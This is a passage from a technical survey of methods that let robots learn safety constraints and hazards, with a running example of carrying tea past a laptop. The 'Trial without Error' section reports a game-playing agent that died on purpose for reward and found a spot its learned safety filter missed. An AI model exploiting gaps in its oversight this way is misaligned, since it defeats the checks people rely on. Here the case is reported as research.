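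When the reward is uncertain, it helps to watch the same task without the suspected hazard. In the example above, if someone puts the laptop away, a person who was avoiding it will take the short route 88 per cent of the time, compared with only 2 per cent for a person who likes the view. One short trip therefore favours the laptop explanation by a factor of about 49. Scobee and Sastry used the same idea in their experiment when they estimated walkers' rewards in an empty space before adding the obstacle.

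A robot can sometimes gather the missing data by acting. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) deals with physical constraints such as hinges and sliding rails, where one recorded motion may fit several types. For example, if a person pulls a cupboard door open by 5 centimetres using a handle 80 centimetres from the hinge, the handle's path differs from a drawer's straight line by less than half a millimetre. The robot chooses the exploratory movements that best distinguish the possibilities. A gentle sideways push on a handle is harmless, but exploring this way with a full cup above a keyboard could cause the spill the robot is supposed to avoid.

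The robot could use slower demonstrations to separate the failure set from the unsafe set. At 0.1 metres per second, even the heavy robot stops within a centimetre, so someone could safely guide it almost up to the cabinet. Tea spills are harder, because a jolt can tip the cup at any speed and no safe demonstration includes a wet keyboard. To learn about them, the robot needs an example of the harm, from a recording, a simulation or a person's description. It can then work out from its own braking and load how early to turn away.

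## Producing negative examples in simulation

A negative example is a state, action or scene labelled unsafe. A careful family's recordings contain none, so researchers can produce them artificially instead of having someone do something unsafe, such as pouring tea into a laptop.

Without negative examples, a classifier can learn to label every state safe. Suppose a network gives each state a score ζ(s) between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed), and training minimises the average of −log ζ(s) over the demonstrated states. The network can reach the lowest possible average, 0, by scoring every state 1, including those above the keyboard.

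Zhang and colleagues trained networks only on safe runs, with an extra term that kept the scores of demonstrated states close to the boundary between allowed and forbidden. This stopped the networks from allowing every state, but their classifications were close to random. On each of five simulated robots, they allowed between 43 and 48 per cent of test states, although the share that should have been allowed ranged from 26 to 77 per cent.

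### Runs that beat the expert

Zhang and colleagues' full method, CF-KKT, takes its negative examples from counterfactual trajectories. A neural network first learns from the safe runs how each action changes the state. The program then takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and makes 64 altered versions by adding random noise to every action. It plays the original and altered actions through the learned model from the same starting state, and scores each run by

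J = Σₕ γʰ r(sₕ, aₕ) + γᴴ V(s_H)

The sum covers the H = 24 steps of the run. V(s_H) estimates the reward still to come from the state where the run ends. A second network learns this estimate from the reward the expert went on to collect. Without V, a run that rushes towards the sofa and gets stuck behind a chair would look like an improvement.

The program keeps every altered run that scores higher than the expert's actions and trains the constraint network to give those runs an average cost above a fixed margin. A version of the KKT conditions, applied one step at a time, keeps the cost of the demonstrated states low.

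A lemma justifies treating an altered run as unsafe if it scores higher than the expert's. If such a run broke no constraint, following it and then continuing in the best permitted way would give a complete, permitted trip with more reward than the expert's. This is impossible because the expert's trip was the best permitted one, so the altered run must break a constraint at some step.

The proof assumes the expert is globally optimal, meaning better than every permitted alternative, whereas the KKT conditions require only local optimality. The proof also assumes that the true laws of motion and the exact value of the best permitted continuation are available. Zhang and colleagues don't expect these assumptions to hold exactly.

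A wrong value estimate can turn a harmless detour into a negative example. Suppose each step subtracts one point and the expert needs 10 more steps to reach the sofa, for a score of −10. An altered run takes 4 steps to a spot behind a chair and would need 7 more to reach the sofa, so its true score is −11. If the value network wasn't trained on that spot and estimates only 4 more steps, the run scores −8, which is higher than the expert's score, so it is labeled unsafe.

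Zhang and colleagues checked the selected runs against the true constraints. On three robots, every selected run contained a forbidden state, and on the other two, 92 and 95 per cent did. The lemma guarantees only that each run contains at least one bad step, but the training raises the average cost of all the steps in the run. On a hopping robot, a quarter of the states in the selected runs were allowed. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, none of the runs broke the limit at the first step and 83 per cent did at the last, so the method also treated the harmless steps before a violation as evidence of danger.

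This check covered the states that the model predicted, but did not establish that a real robot would have reached them. On the five robots, the added noise pushed more than 60 per cent of the altered commands to the motors' limits. The model had learned only from the expert's driving, so its predictions of the physics are least reliable for these commands. For the tea problem, at least, the model would only have to predict that a straighter path gets the cup to the sofa sooner, not that the tea would spill.

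The counterfactual runs and the KKT conditions tend to err in opposite directions. The table gives the percentage of test states that each version of the network allowed.

| Robot and limit | Truly allowed | Counterfactuals only | KKT only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77 | 0 | 99 | 68 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 63 | 0 | 89 | 53 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45 | 0 | 59 | 24 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 51 | 0 | 39 | 36 |
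| Walker, forward speed | 26 | 0 | 69 | 20 |

With counterfactuals alone, the network ranked states well by safety, but it set the boundary so low that it classified every state as unsafe. Three of the robots trained with it broke few or no limits because they achieved almost nothing.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions as the area they share divided by the area covered by either. The overlap averaged 0.707 for CF-KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE, the best of the other methods. They had every method mark the worst-scoring 15 per cent of the map as unsafe, so the overlap measures how well a method located the region, not how well it estimated the region's size.

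On the five walking and running robots, violations fell by 34.6 to 96.8 per cent compared with ICSDICE. The largest drop was from 87.5 to 2.8 violating steps per 1,000. The walker still broke its limit on 74 steps per 1,000, which is far too many for a hard limit. CF-KKT also used only safe runs to learn the constraint, but the team trained the robots' final policies partly on 200,000 steps of less careful behaviour, after removing the steps that the constraint forbade.

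### Unvisited states as a mixture

The robot's shortcut over the laptop starts at the kitchen door and ends at the sofa, which are both safe places. Labelling every state on the trip unsafe is therefore wrong, and once the robot's trips start to resemble the family's, the same state will appear as both a safe and an unsafe example.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, treat the states on such trips as an unlabelled mixture. Only the demonstrated states have a label, which is "safe". If every safe state has the same chance, f, of appearing in the demonstrations and so receiving its label, then

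P(labelled | s) = f × P(safe | s)

A classifier can learn the probability that a state is labelled by separating demonstrated states from the others. Suppose f is 0.4 and the classifier gives the kitchen door a 0.3 probability of being labelled. The usual threshold of 0.5 would classify the door as unsafe, but dividing 0.3 by f gives a 0.75 probability that it is safe. Peng and Billard made this correction by lowering the threshold to 0.5f, and they chose f by hand in each of their three tests.

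The equation holds only if the family and the reward-seeking robot visit safe places in similar proportions. A family that never walks behind the sofa violates this assumption. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) replaced that assumption with a rule based on distance. The robot generates trips that earn more reward than the demonstrations and measures how far each state on them lies from the nearest demonstrated state. States beyond a threshold become negative examples, and most closer states stay unlabelled. An ordinary classifier then learns from the two labelled groups.

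Setting the threshold means guessing how large the forbidden region is. The method forbids nearly everything nobody demonstrated if the threshold is zero, and misses real hazards if it is too large. The distance rule also can't distinguish between two unfamiliar places on the same shortcut. If the direct route crosses both the laptop and a rug that no demonstrator walked on, the robot may learn to avoid both.

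In a simulated test, a robot arm had to reach a goal between tall cylinders. The constraint learned from ten demonstrations covered 94 per cent of the forbidden points, but only 48 per cent of the points it ruled out were truly forbidden, so it wrongly closed off about as much free space as the cylinders filled. The arm entered the truly forbidden region on 0.47 per cent of steps. In a variant with a hidden speed limit, the arm broke the limit on 3.5 per cent of steps, compared with 28 per cent under Malik and colleagues' method.

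The researchers also had a robot avoid moving close to or over four cups, and the learned constraint still worked after they shifted the start and goal positions. This resembles the tea problem, but the demonstrations came from a program that could already avoid the cups.

Methods that keep generating new shortcuts can also stop marking old hazards as unsafe. Once the robot has learned to avoid the left side of the laptop, its new trips contain no states there, and small errors in later updates can make that side look allowed again. Peng and Billard store the clearest negative examples from every round and reuse them. Without the stored examples, accuracy kept rising and falling in one of their simulated tests.

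They also reran a comparison in which Malik and colleagues' method had beaten an ordinary classifier on HalfCheetah. The two methods had learned equally accurate constraints. However, the classifier gave a score of 0.5 to states that both the robot and the expert visited. This score counted as a small cost at every step, so the penalty weight kept growing until the robot earned little reward. A robot can therefore perform poorly because of how it uses the negative examples rather than because of the examples themselves.

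### Injecting failures into a task

A simulator can also produce failures directly. *FailSafe* (2025) introduces a system that disturbs a simulated robot arm partway through a task by shifting or rotating its movement, or by freezing the arm for a while. The system saves the run as a failure only if the task then fails, which may happen several steps after the disturbance. The label comes from the simulated outcome, so it is as reliable as the simulator's physics and success test.

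In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built more than 36,000 examples this way, about half of them failures. In 52 simulated tasks, they made the gripper stay open when it should have closed, miss its target, handle the wrong object or leave the right one in the wrong place. They could not disturb runs that a real robot had completed, so they changed the instructions. For example, a recording of a robot putting a cup on a shelf becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to "put the cup in the sink".

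The team checked whether the generated failures were realistic by running an existing robot policy on 92 simulated tasks and classifying three of its failures on each by hand. The mix of failure types was similar to the one they had designed. Their detector, trained on the generated examples, judged 77 to 86 per cent of actions correctly on three sets of real recordings. GPT-4o, which had no such training, judged 77 to 80 per cent correctly.

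These labels describe task failure, not harm. A robot can deliver tea successfully even if it carries the cup over a laptop on the way, and it can fail to grasp the cup without endangering anything. Injected failures could supply safety examples if the simulator also recorded what broke, burned or got wet.

A video model can recreate a failure from one recording in the scene of another. In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) took the arm movements from a real failure, such as dropping a reel of electronic parts, and used the model to generate video of what those movements would do in a scene where the robot had succeeded. Out of 108 attempts at an industrial task, they selected 75 clips of failures. Six of these showed a different failure from the one intended, so the team labelled each clip by what happened in it.

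Adding the 75 clips to 66 real recordings raised the number of real failures a detector caught from 28 to 33 out of 36. False alarms fell from five to none in 41 successful runs. Reviewers removed 9.8 per cent of the industrial videos as unsuitable, for example for visual faults. However, a clip can look convincing and still have the wrong physics, and a test with solid reels does not show how accurately the model would simulate spilled tea.

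### Generated household hazards

Very little of this evidence comes from homes. Zhang and colleagues tested CF-KKT on mazes and locomotion, Peng and Billard's closest case to a household task is a robot avoiding cups, and the injected failures come mostly from tabletop or factory tasks. The evidence about household hazards comes from generated scenes, which can be used to teach a model to recognise danger but not how to move an arm.

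In *Hazards in Daily Life?*, Song, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) had several language-model agents brainstorm scenes involving household hazards, hygiene and child safety, such as medicine on the floor where a child could swallow it. Their system turned the descriptions into simulated 3D rooms in which a robot learned to find and deal with the problem. They report that their task descriptions and scenes were more diverse than those of other generated environments, but diversity does not show that the scenes are realistic or include the most common accidents.

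Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HomeGuard*, started from photographs of real rooms, because images generated from nothing tend to have distorted proportions and too little clutter. Their dataset, HomeSafe, contains 10,257 unsafe and 5,710 safe scenes, each with an instruction that sounds harmless. It was built in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks at a photograph and one of 33 safety principles, invents an everyday instruction and plans an edit that makes the instruction dangerous. It also plans a safe version for the same instruction.
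2. An image editor carries out the plans. For "heat food in the microwave", one picture might show a metal bowl inside and the other a ceramic bowl.
3. A large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, rejects distorted pictures, unsafe scenes without a clear hazard and safe scenes that still contain one.
4. Another program draws boxes around the objects involved, and the same Qwen model describes them and writes out the reasoning that leads to the verdict.

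The matched pairs teach the model which detail matters. If every microwave in the training data held something metal, the model could learn to treat microwaves themselves as unsafe. But the pairs are not perfectly controlled. Gemini plans the safe version separately, working from the original photograph, and may leave the photograph unedited if it already shows everything the task needs. The unsafe version always contains an edit, so a model could partly learn to recognise edited pictures.

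Lu and colleagues trained two models on these scenes and tested them on 784 other pictures that the same process had produced and people had checked. The table compares the larger model with its base model and a leading commercial model.

| Model | Unsafe scenes flagged | Correct hazard named | Safe scenes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 67.6% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
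| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5% | 61.0% | 25.2% |
| HomeGuard-8B | 91.0% | 74.9% | 13.1% |

In about one unsafe scene in six, the gap between the first two columns, HomeGuard raised an alarm without identifying the right hazard. This matters for learning constraints because a robot that moved whatever the model identified as the hazard could leave the danger in place. If a household gives 100 instructions a day and one of them is dangerous, a robot with these error rates would also give about 14 false warnings for each real one.

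On four outside benchmarks, HomeGuard-8B flagged between 78 and 95 per cent of the hazards. Two of them also contained safe scenes, and it wrongly flagged 25 and 31 per cent of these, roughly twice its rate on its own test. One of the two uses pictures from a simulator, which differ from the training photographs. The low false-alarm rate on its own test may therefore be partly due to how that test's pictures were made.

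### Labels that repeat an opinion

Running the simulator shows whether an injected error actually causes a failure, but nothing burns or breaks in a generated hazard scene, so its label is a judgement. In HomeSafe, Gemini proposes hazards and Qwen filters out the unconvincing ones. Qwen also checks whether HomeGuard, a smaller Qwen model, has named the right hazard. An error shared by these models could pass every automatic stage and raise the final score.

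People checked the test pictures, which limits the problem there, but the paper describes only automatic filters for the training scenes. Human-written principles can also be wrong. Under one of the 33, keeping many potted plants in a bedroom is unsafe because they release carbon dioxide at night. The plants release very little compared with a sleeping person, but such a bedroom gets the same "unsafe" label as a metal bowl in a microwave.

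Another principle is to keep liquids away from electronics, which covers the tea problem almost exactly. In one example, an unaided planner produces a path that risks pouring liquid over a switched-on laptop. When HomeGuard draws a box around the laptop, the planner moves the laptop out of the way first. In simulated household tasks, HomeGuard's warnings raised the share of tasks that a planner completed safely from 30 to 46 per cent. Lu and colleagues have not yet tested HomeGuard on a physical robot, and it works only from still, two-dimensional images. The box marks the laptop in the image without specifying how many centimetres away the cup must stay.

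### Hazards nobody generated

Dorofeev, Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *Learning of Robot Safety Policies via Adversarial Synthetic Scenarios*, tested a simple household hazard, a can standing too close to the edge of a table. They trained a classifier on frames from five simulated videos. Of the cans it labelled unsafe, 99 per cent were unsafe, but it missed 31 per cent of the unsafe cans. They suggest that the training videos contained too few cases near the boundary, where a can is only just too close.

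They conclude that finding the right scenes is harder than learning from them. A cup may fall off a table only if the robot slightly misjudges the edge, the surface is slippery and somebody bumps the table. Random generation will rarely produce that combination. They propose a game in which one player searches a simulated copy of the home for accidents that the current safety rules allow, and the other adds a rule each time the first player finds one. They have not yet tested the game.

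Even a persistent player can find only accidents that the simulator can represent. *Don't forget to put the milk back!* (2024) presents 1,000 dangerous or unsanitary scenes in a simulated home, and its detection method found more than 90 per cent of them. But the simulator recorded only that a box was on the living room floor, not whether it blocked the doorway. The box therefore could not be labelled as a tripping hazard, and overlooking it did not lower the 90 per cent figure.

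## Finding out what is dangerous without causing harm

A robot in a real home will meet hazards that no simulator included. If it learns by trial and error, it has to take a dangerous action to discover the danger. In the tea problem, it would have to spill tea on a keyboard at least once. Researchers have tried to avoid this by moving more of the trial and error out of the real world. In the earliest method below, the robot explores in the real world while a person watches, whereas in the latest ones it explores mostly inside a model it has learned.

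### A person who blocks dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a learning program and blocked each catastrophic action before it took effect, substituting a safe one. The program received a penalty for the action it had proposed. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over permanently.

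The tests used three Atari video games, slowed down so the person could keep up. The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Without oversight, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With 4.5 hours of human oversight followed by the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

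The Road Runner program could score more points by dying at the right moment, because it then replayed the first level, where it scored more. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of dying, but after 16 million frames the program found a spot at the top of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The team then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A robot that keeps learning will tend to find such gaps in a learned safety filter whenever they lead to more reward.

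The Blocker also has to stay on. Programs that received only a large penalty, with no blocking, never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, forgetting seemed to be the cause, because even after the program had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

The main obstacle is the amount of human labour, which Saunders and colleagues estimate with a simple formula:

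C = t × ρ × N

The total time a person must watch is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations for each catastrophic one and by the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the program had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A household robot that rarely does anything dangerous would therefore need longer supervision than one that often does.

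The person must also be able to intervene in time. In all three games, a last-moment change of action could prevent the catastrophes. A person could stop a cup drifting towards a laptop, but not tea already sloshing over the rim.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) addresses the labour problem with a second learning program that decides when to step in, what to do instead and when to hand back control. A person still has to be available as a backstop.

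### Risk estimates learned beforehand

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, let the robot learn from a limited number of deliberate violations before it starts on the task. From these it estimates the risk of each action:

Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here c(s) is 1 if state s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is the discount factor. A task policy trained only to maximize reward proposes an action. If the estimated risk exceeds a threshold ε, a separate recovery policy, trained only to reduce risk, acts instead.

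The two settings determine how early the robot reacts. In one simulated navigation task, the discount factor γ was 0.8 and the risk threshold ε was 0.3. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a risk of 0.8⁵, or 0.33, which triggers the recovery policy. At six steps the risk is 0.26, so the task policy stays in control, and a robot that needs six steps to stop would react too late.

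The physical test used a surgical robot arm that had to reach a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, guided by camera images. To collect the initial data, the team repeatedly steered the arm towards the nearest obstacle, and 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps contained a violation. The arm then achieved about three times as many successes per violation as it did with the next best method. In simulation, the advantage was between 2 and 20 times.

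Violations still occurred, for different reasons in different tasks. When a simulated robot had to pull out one block without toppling any others, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95 per cent of the remaining violations. The robot had detected the danger but couldn't escape it, and Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that it could call a person at that point. When the surgical arm touched an obstacle, the recovery policy was never in control, so the risk estimate had missed the danger. Touching a plastic obstacle does little harm, but a family would not want to supply 649 steps of data in which a robot spills hot tea on a laptop.

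### Questions about imagined behaviour

A robot can also learn what is dangerous by asking a person about hypothetical behavior instead of causing accidents. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, in which the robot first learns a model of how the world responds to its actions. It then uses the model to generate hypothetical runs, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels, and the robot converts their predictions into rewards for planning.

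Labelling random runs would waste the person's time, so the program searches for a run τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the probability of the run under the model, J measures how useful a label would be, and λ controls how realistic the run has to be. ReQueST uses four versions of J in turn:

- **Disagreement:** the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each network's predicted labels and the average prediction. This finds runs that the networks judge differently.
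- **Highest predicted reward:** the sum of predicted rewards. If the networks wrongly approve of a route over the laptop, this search is likely to show it to the person.
- **Lowest predicted reward:** the same sum with its sign reversed, which adds examples of unsafe states.
- **Novelty:** the average distance from runs that the person has already labelled.

In one test, a simulated robot on a flat map had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It trained in a corner far from the trap and was then placed next to the trap. ReQueST recognised every unsafe state, and its robot never entered the trap. Methods that used feedback only on real runs from the training corner recognised none of the unsafe states, and their robots crashed 75 per cent of the time.

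The conditions in these experiments were favourable. A program with access to the true answers stood in for the person, and λ was zero, so ReQueST could query any point on the map. The world models were trained mostly on random movements, which can enter unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues argue that this data only has to be collected once for all the later tasks that reuse the model, and that safe demonstrations could replace it.

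In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested that suggestion with real people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated three-dimensional arena, having been told to stay away from its edge. Contractors then worked one at a time, for ten hours in total, watching imagined clips and drawing a curve of how good each moment was. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and another 200 showed what the system rated highest or lowest at that point.

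The robot's task was to collect three apples without falling off the edge. An ordinary learner collected all three only after more than 900 falls. ReQueST collected two on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all caused by the contractors' mistakes. Removing every run that contained a fall and collecting new feedback did not significantly change how safely the robot behaved afterwards.

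This last result depends on people being able to recognise danger before harm occurs. The contractors gave low scores to positions near the edge, so the model never had to predict a fall. Rahtz and colleagues point out that this approach fails for a robot gripping a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, because nothing looks wrong until the grip opens. When a robot carries tea over a laptop, the danger is visible before anything spills. The model only has to predict that the cup will pass above the keyboard, which a person can mark as unsafe.

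Both versions of ReQueST turn the labels into rewards, so a robot that needs a hard limit would have to use the labels in a safety filter instead.

*Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues, 2025) has people and chatbots challenge a robot's assumptions about a setting, such as a house with curious children and pets, before the robot acts there. Some questions about danger can be answered this way, without a world model.

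### Latent safety filters

A person can't answer a question about every action while the robot is moving. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore built a safety filter that looks ahead by itself. It has three learned parts:

1. A world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, z, called the latent state, and predicts how z changes with each action.
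2. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on images labelled safe or failed, gives a negative score to states in the failure set.
3. A value function V(z) finds the unsafe set.

The value function satisfies the recursion

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[ V(z′) ] }

where z′ is the next latent state after action a. A negative V means that failure is unavoidable, the reverse of the sign used for V earlier. Suppose the classifier gives a level cup a score of 1, a tilted cup 0.4 and spilled tea −1. If the arm is swinging a tilted cup so fast that the tea will spill whether it brakes or not, V is min(0.4, −1) = −1, although nothing has spilled yet. If braking would bring the cup level again and keep it safe, V is min(0.4, 1) = 0.4.

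The program learns V by reinforcement learning inside the world model, using a discounted version that is easier to solve:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[ V(z′) ] }

The discount also delays the warning. If γ is 0.9 and every state scores 1 until an unavoidable spill, V is still slightly positive seven steps before the spill. A γ closer to 1 gives an earlier warning.

While the robot works, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If V falls to or below a small threshold, a fallback policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest V. On a physical arm, the filter let people steer freely as they lifted an open bag of Skittles but corrected movements that would have spilled the sweets. In the quantitative comparison, it reduced failures by 63.6 per cent relative to a policy trained by imitation.

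Changing the constraint normally means training a new safety filter. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by treating a state as a failure if its similarity to a specified example passes a calibrated threshold. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), Tabbara, Yang and Sibai trained one filter to accept written constraints such as "avoid the milk box". They tested it on simulated arms whose controllers ignored the constraint. In the stacking tasks, the constraint named the block to pick up next, and the controller always reached for a wrong one.

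| Task | Measure | No filter | Filter given exact positions | Filter given camera images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Runs that hit a named object | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block | Runs completed | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping a table | Runs that hit a named object | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping a table | Dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks | Runs with only correct blocks picked up | 0% | 82% | 80% |
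| Stacking four blocks | Runs with only correct blocks picked up | 0% | 94% | 64% |

The filter responded to the constraint's wording. In separate runs of the block-moving task, the arm touched an object 74 per cent of the time when the constraint didn't mention it, and 26 per cent of the time when it did. When the constraint mentioned an object that was absent from the filter's training, the arm touched it 52 per cent of the time. These collision rates are far too high for a hard limit, and the wiping robot completed little of its task.

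Tabbara and colleagues hoped vision-language models could label the failures, so that no one would have to define each one. They asked eleven models to judge 250 images of failures and 250 safe images. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, caught 56.4 per cent of the failures. Another model caught 85.6 per cent but also flagged 64.4 per cent of the safe images, and two labelled every image safe. The team therefore trained the filter on distances supplied by the simulator, which aren't available in a real kitchen.

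### World models that have never seen a spill

Latent safety filters are meant to prevent accidents, but their world models learn what accidents look like from recordings of them. Nakamura and colleagues included unsafe demonstrations in their training data and say that any assurance holds only relative to that data. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a filter to stop a simulated robot arm from toppling a vase, and 1,286 of the 3,000 training runs were failures.

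*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows what can happen when a world model's training data lacks failures. The data included no examples of a simulated car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model was used to predict what would happen if the car drove into that region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions would learn that driving in is harmless. Similarly, a model trained only on examples of a robot carrying tea carefully might predict that a tipped cup stays full.

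Their remedy, UNISafe, makes the robot avoid situations that the model doesn't know. Several networks predict the next latent state, and the filter measures their disagreement, u. It then replaces the classifier's score with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive scaling factor. If u exceeds the limit ε, the score is negative, and the recursion treats the unfamiliar state like a failure. The team sets ε from recorded runs so that a chosen share of familiar movements, such as 95 per cent, stays below it. This method needs no example of the unseen accident, and the robot can start turning back before it reaches unfamiliar territory.

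But networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer. Cao and Bansal added a slippery zone that made a simulated car move 1.5 times as fast as in training, and the networks' disagreement stayed below the limit until the car crashed. The opposite problem appeared in the vase task, where UNISafe often treated ordinary states as unfamiliar and stalled when the researchers changed the model's time step or delayed its images. It still had the fewest failures of the methods tested under those changes.

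Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with what the camera shows next. From recent errors it calculates a radius q, and it judges an action by the worst value within that distance of the predicted state ẑ:

V̄(ẑ) = min{ V(z) : ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q }

When predictions are accurate, q is small and the filter rarely interferes, but q can grow to a fixed cap when they are inaccurate. In the vase task, this filter had the fewest failures under normal conditions and the highest success rate after the researchers disturbed the model.

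The team also ran 480 trials in which a physical arm replayed recorded attempts to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When images were delayed, the team's filter rescued twice as many of the failing attempts as the next best method. However, the mathematical guarantee covers only how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, so it doesn't limit how often the tomato lands on the floor. The filter also becomes more cautious only after observing an error, which may be too late to stop a slippery mug from falling.

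Neither filter can use information that the world model has discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes research showing that a model can predict its own next latent state well while discarding information that matters for control. Images of a full cup and an empty one, for example, may differ by only a few pixels. Training the model on safety labels as well can help preserve such details, but someone then has to supply labelled failures.

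Simulation can supply failures without risk, like the generated ones described earlier, provided the simulator gets the physics right. Nakamura and colleagues chose a learned world model partly because they consider current simulators inadequate for problems such as handling liquids.

The remaining option is to cause small failures with harmless objects. The tomato filter learned from 150 failed runs, each of which required little more cleanup than picking up a tomato. For the porcelain cup, Rahtz and colleagues suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that the model generalises. A family could let the robot spill cold water over a tray with a plastic box in place of the laptop. Water moves much like tea, so the robot could learn which movements cause a spill. But it would not learn that water ruins a laptop, so a person would have to label every spill on the box as a failure. A plastic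 cup is also lighter than a porcelain one and may slip from the gripper differently, so the robot would still need an uncertainty limit when it first picks up the porcelain cup.

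## Learning constraints from human corrections

Someone watching a robot carry tea can prevent a spill by pushing its arm away from a laptop, and the robot can learn from that push. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people. Each record contains the robot's planned path, the moment the person stepped in, and the path they chose instead. A robot arm can also measure the direction and force of a push.

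Careful demonstrators keep the cup well away from the laptop, so their recordings give little evidence about where the danger begins. A robot with a wrong constraint goes closer than they would. If someone pushes it away when the cup is 12 centimetres from the laptop, they found the planned path unacceptable and the new one better, so the limit is probably nearby. Wang assumes only that the person prefers the new path to the one it replaced, whereas the KKT methods require a demonstration to be the best path possible.

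The force of a push is hard to interpret because it depends on how strong the person is and how stiffly the robot arm resists. The person may also have pushed for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Pushes that change the reward

Bajcsy and colleagues introduced an older approach in 2017, which Losey and colleagues developed further. It treats a push as evidence about the reward. A push moves only one point of the planned path ξᵣ, so the robot bends the neighbouring parts to fit and takes the resulting smooth path, ξₕ, as the one the person wanted. It then updates its reward weights w:

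w_new = w_old + α [ Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ) ]

Φ is the list of feature totals along a path, and α sets the size of the update. The robot plans again with the new weights and continues the task.

In the earlier example with a 4-step route over the laptop and a 6-step route round the table, suppose 2 of the 4 steps are above the keyboard. The weight on steps above the keyboard starts at 0. A push moves the path clear of the keyboard, reducing the number of these steps from 2 to 0, so with α = 1 the weight becomes 0 + (0 − 2) = −2. The short route now loses 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 points and the long route loses 6, so the robot goes round the table.

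More pushes would increase the penalty's weight, but people have no reason to push once the robot takes a detour. The weight therefore stops growing when it is large enough for the current task, and a more urgent task can outweigh it.

The method works well within one task. Losey and colleagues had ten people correct a robot arm that carried a cup over a laptop, tilted the cup or held it too high. People used less force and spent less time pushing when the arm learned from their pushes than when it gave way and then returned to its old path. They rated how well the arm understood what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7 when it learned and 1.7 when it didn't, but they didn't find the learning arm more predictable.

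In a second study, with 12 people, the arm updated only the feature that a push had changed most. It made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and it learned better weights when both the cup's angle and height needed correcting. When only the height was wrong, it learned the height less accurately. *TATIC* (2026), which infers people's intentions from physical corrections, still lists reward updates among the main uses of a push.

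### Safe MPC Alignment

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use corrections to learn a limit. Their robot uses model predictive control (MPC), which means that it plans a short way ahead, takes the first action and plans again. The plan ξ must satisfy

g(ξ; θ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(ξ) ≤ 0

The designers choose the features φ, and the robot has to learn the r weights θ. The weight of φ₀ is fixed at 1, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number would leave the limit unchanged. The robot looks for the plan that minimises

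B(ξ, θ) = J(ξ) − γ ln(−g(ξ; θ))

J is the cost of the task, such as time and effort, and γ controls how cautious the robot is. The logarithm acts as a barrier because the second term grows without bound as the plan approaches the limit.

In the earlier tea example, x was the distance in centimetres between the cup's path and the straight line, and the detour cost was 2x². Let the limit be g = θ − x, so the cup must stay at least θ centimetres out. The robot starts with a range of 0 to 40 for θ and uses 20 as its estimate. With γ = 500, it minimises 2x² − 500 ln(x − 20), which puts the cup at x = 25. If urgency multiplies the detour cost by 100, the cup passes at x = 20.06. The cup moves closer to the estimated limit but never crosses it, unlike with the robot that learned a reward weight.

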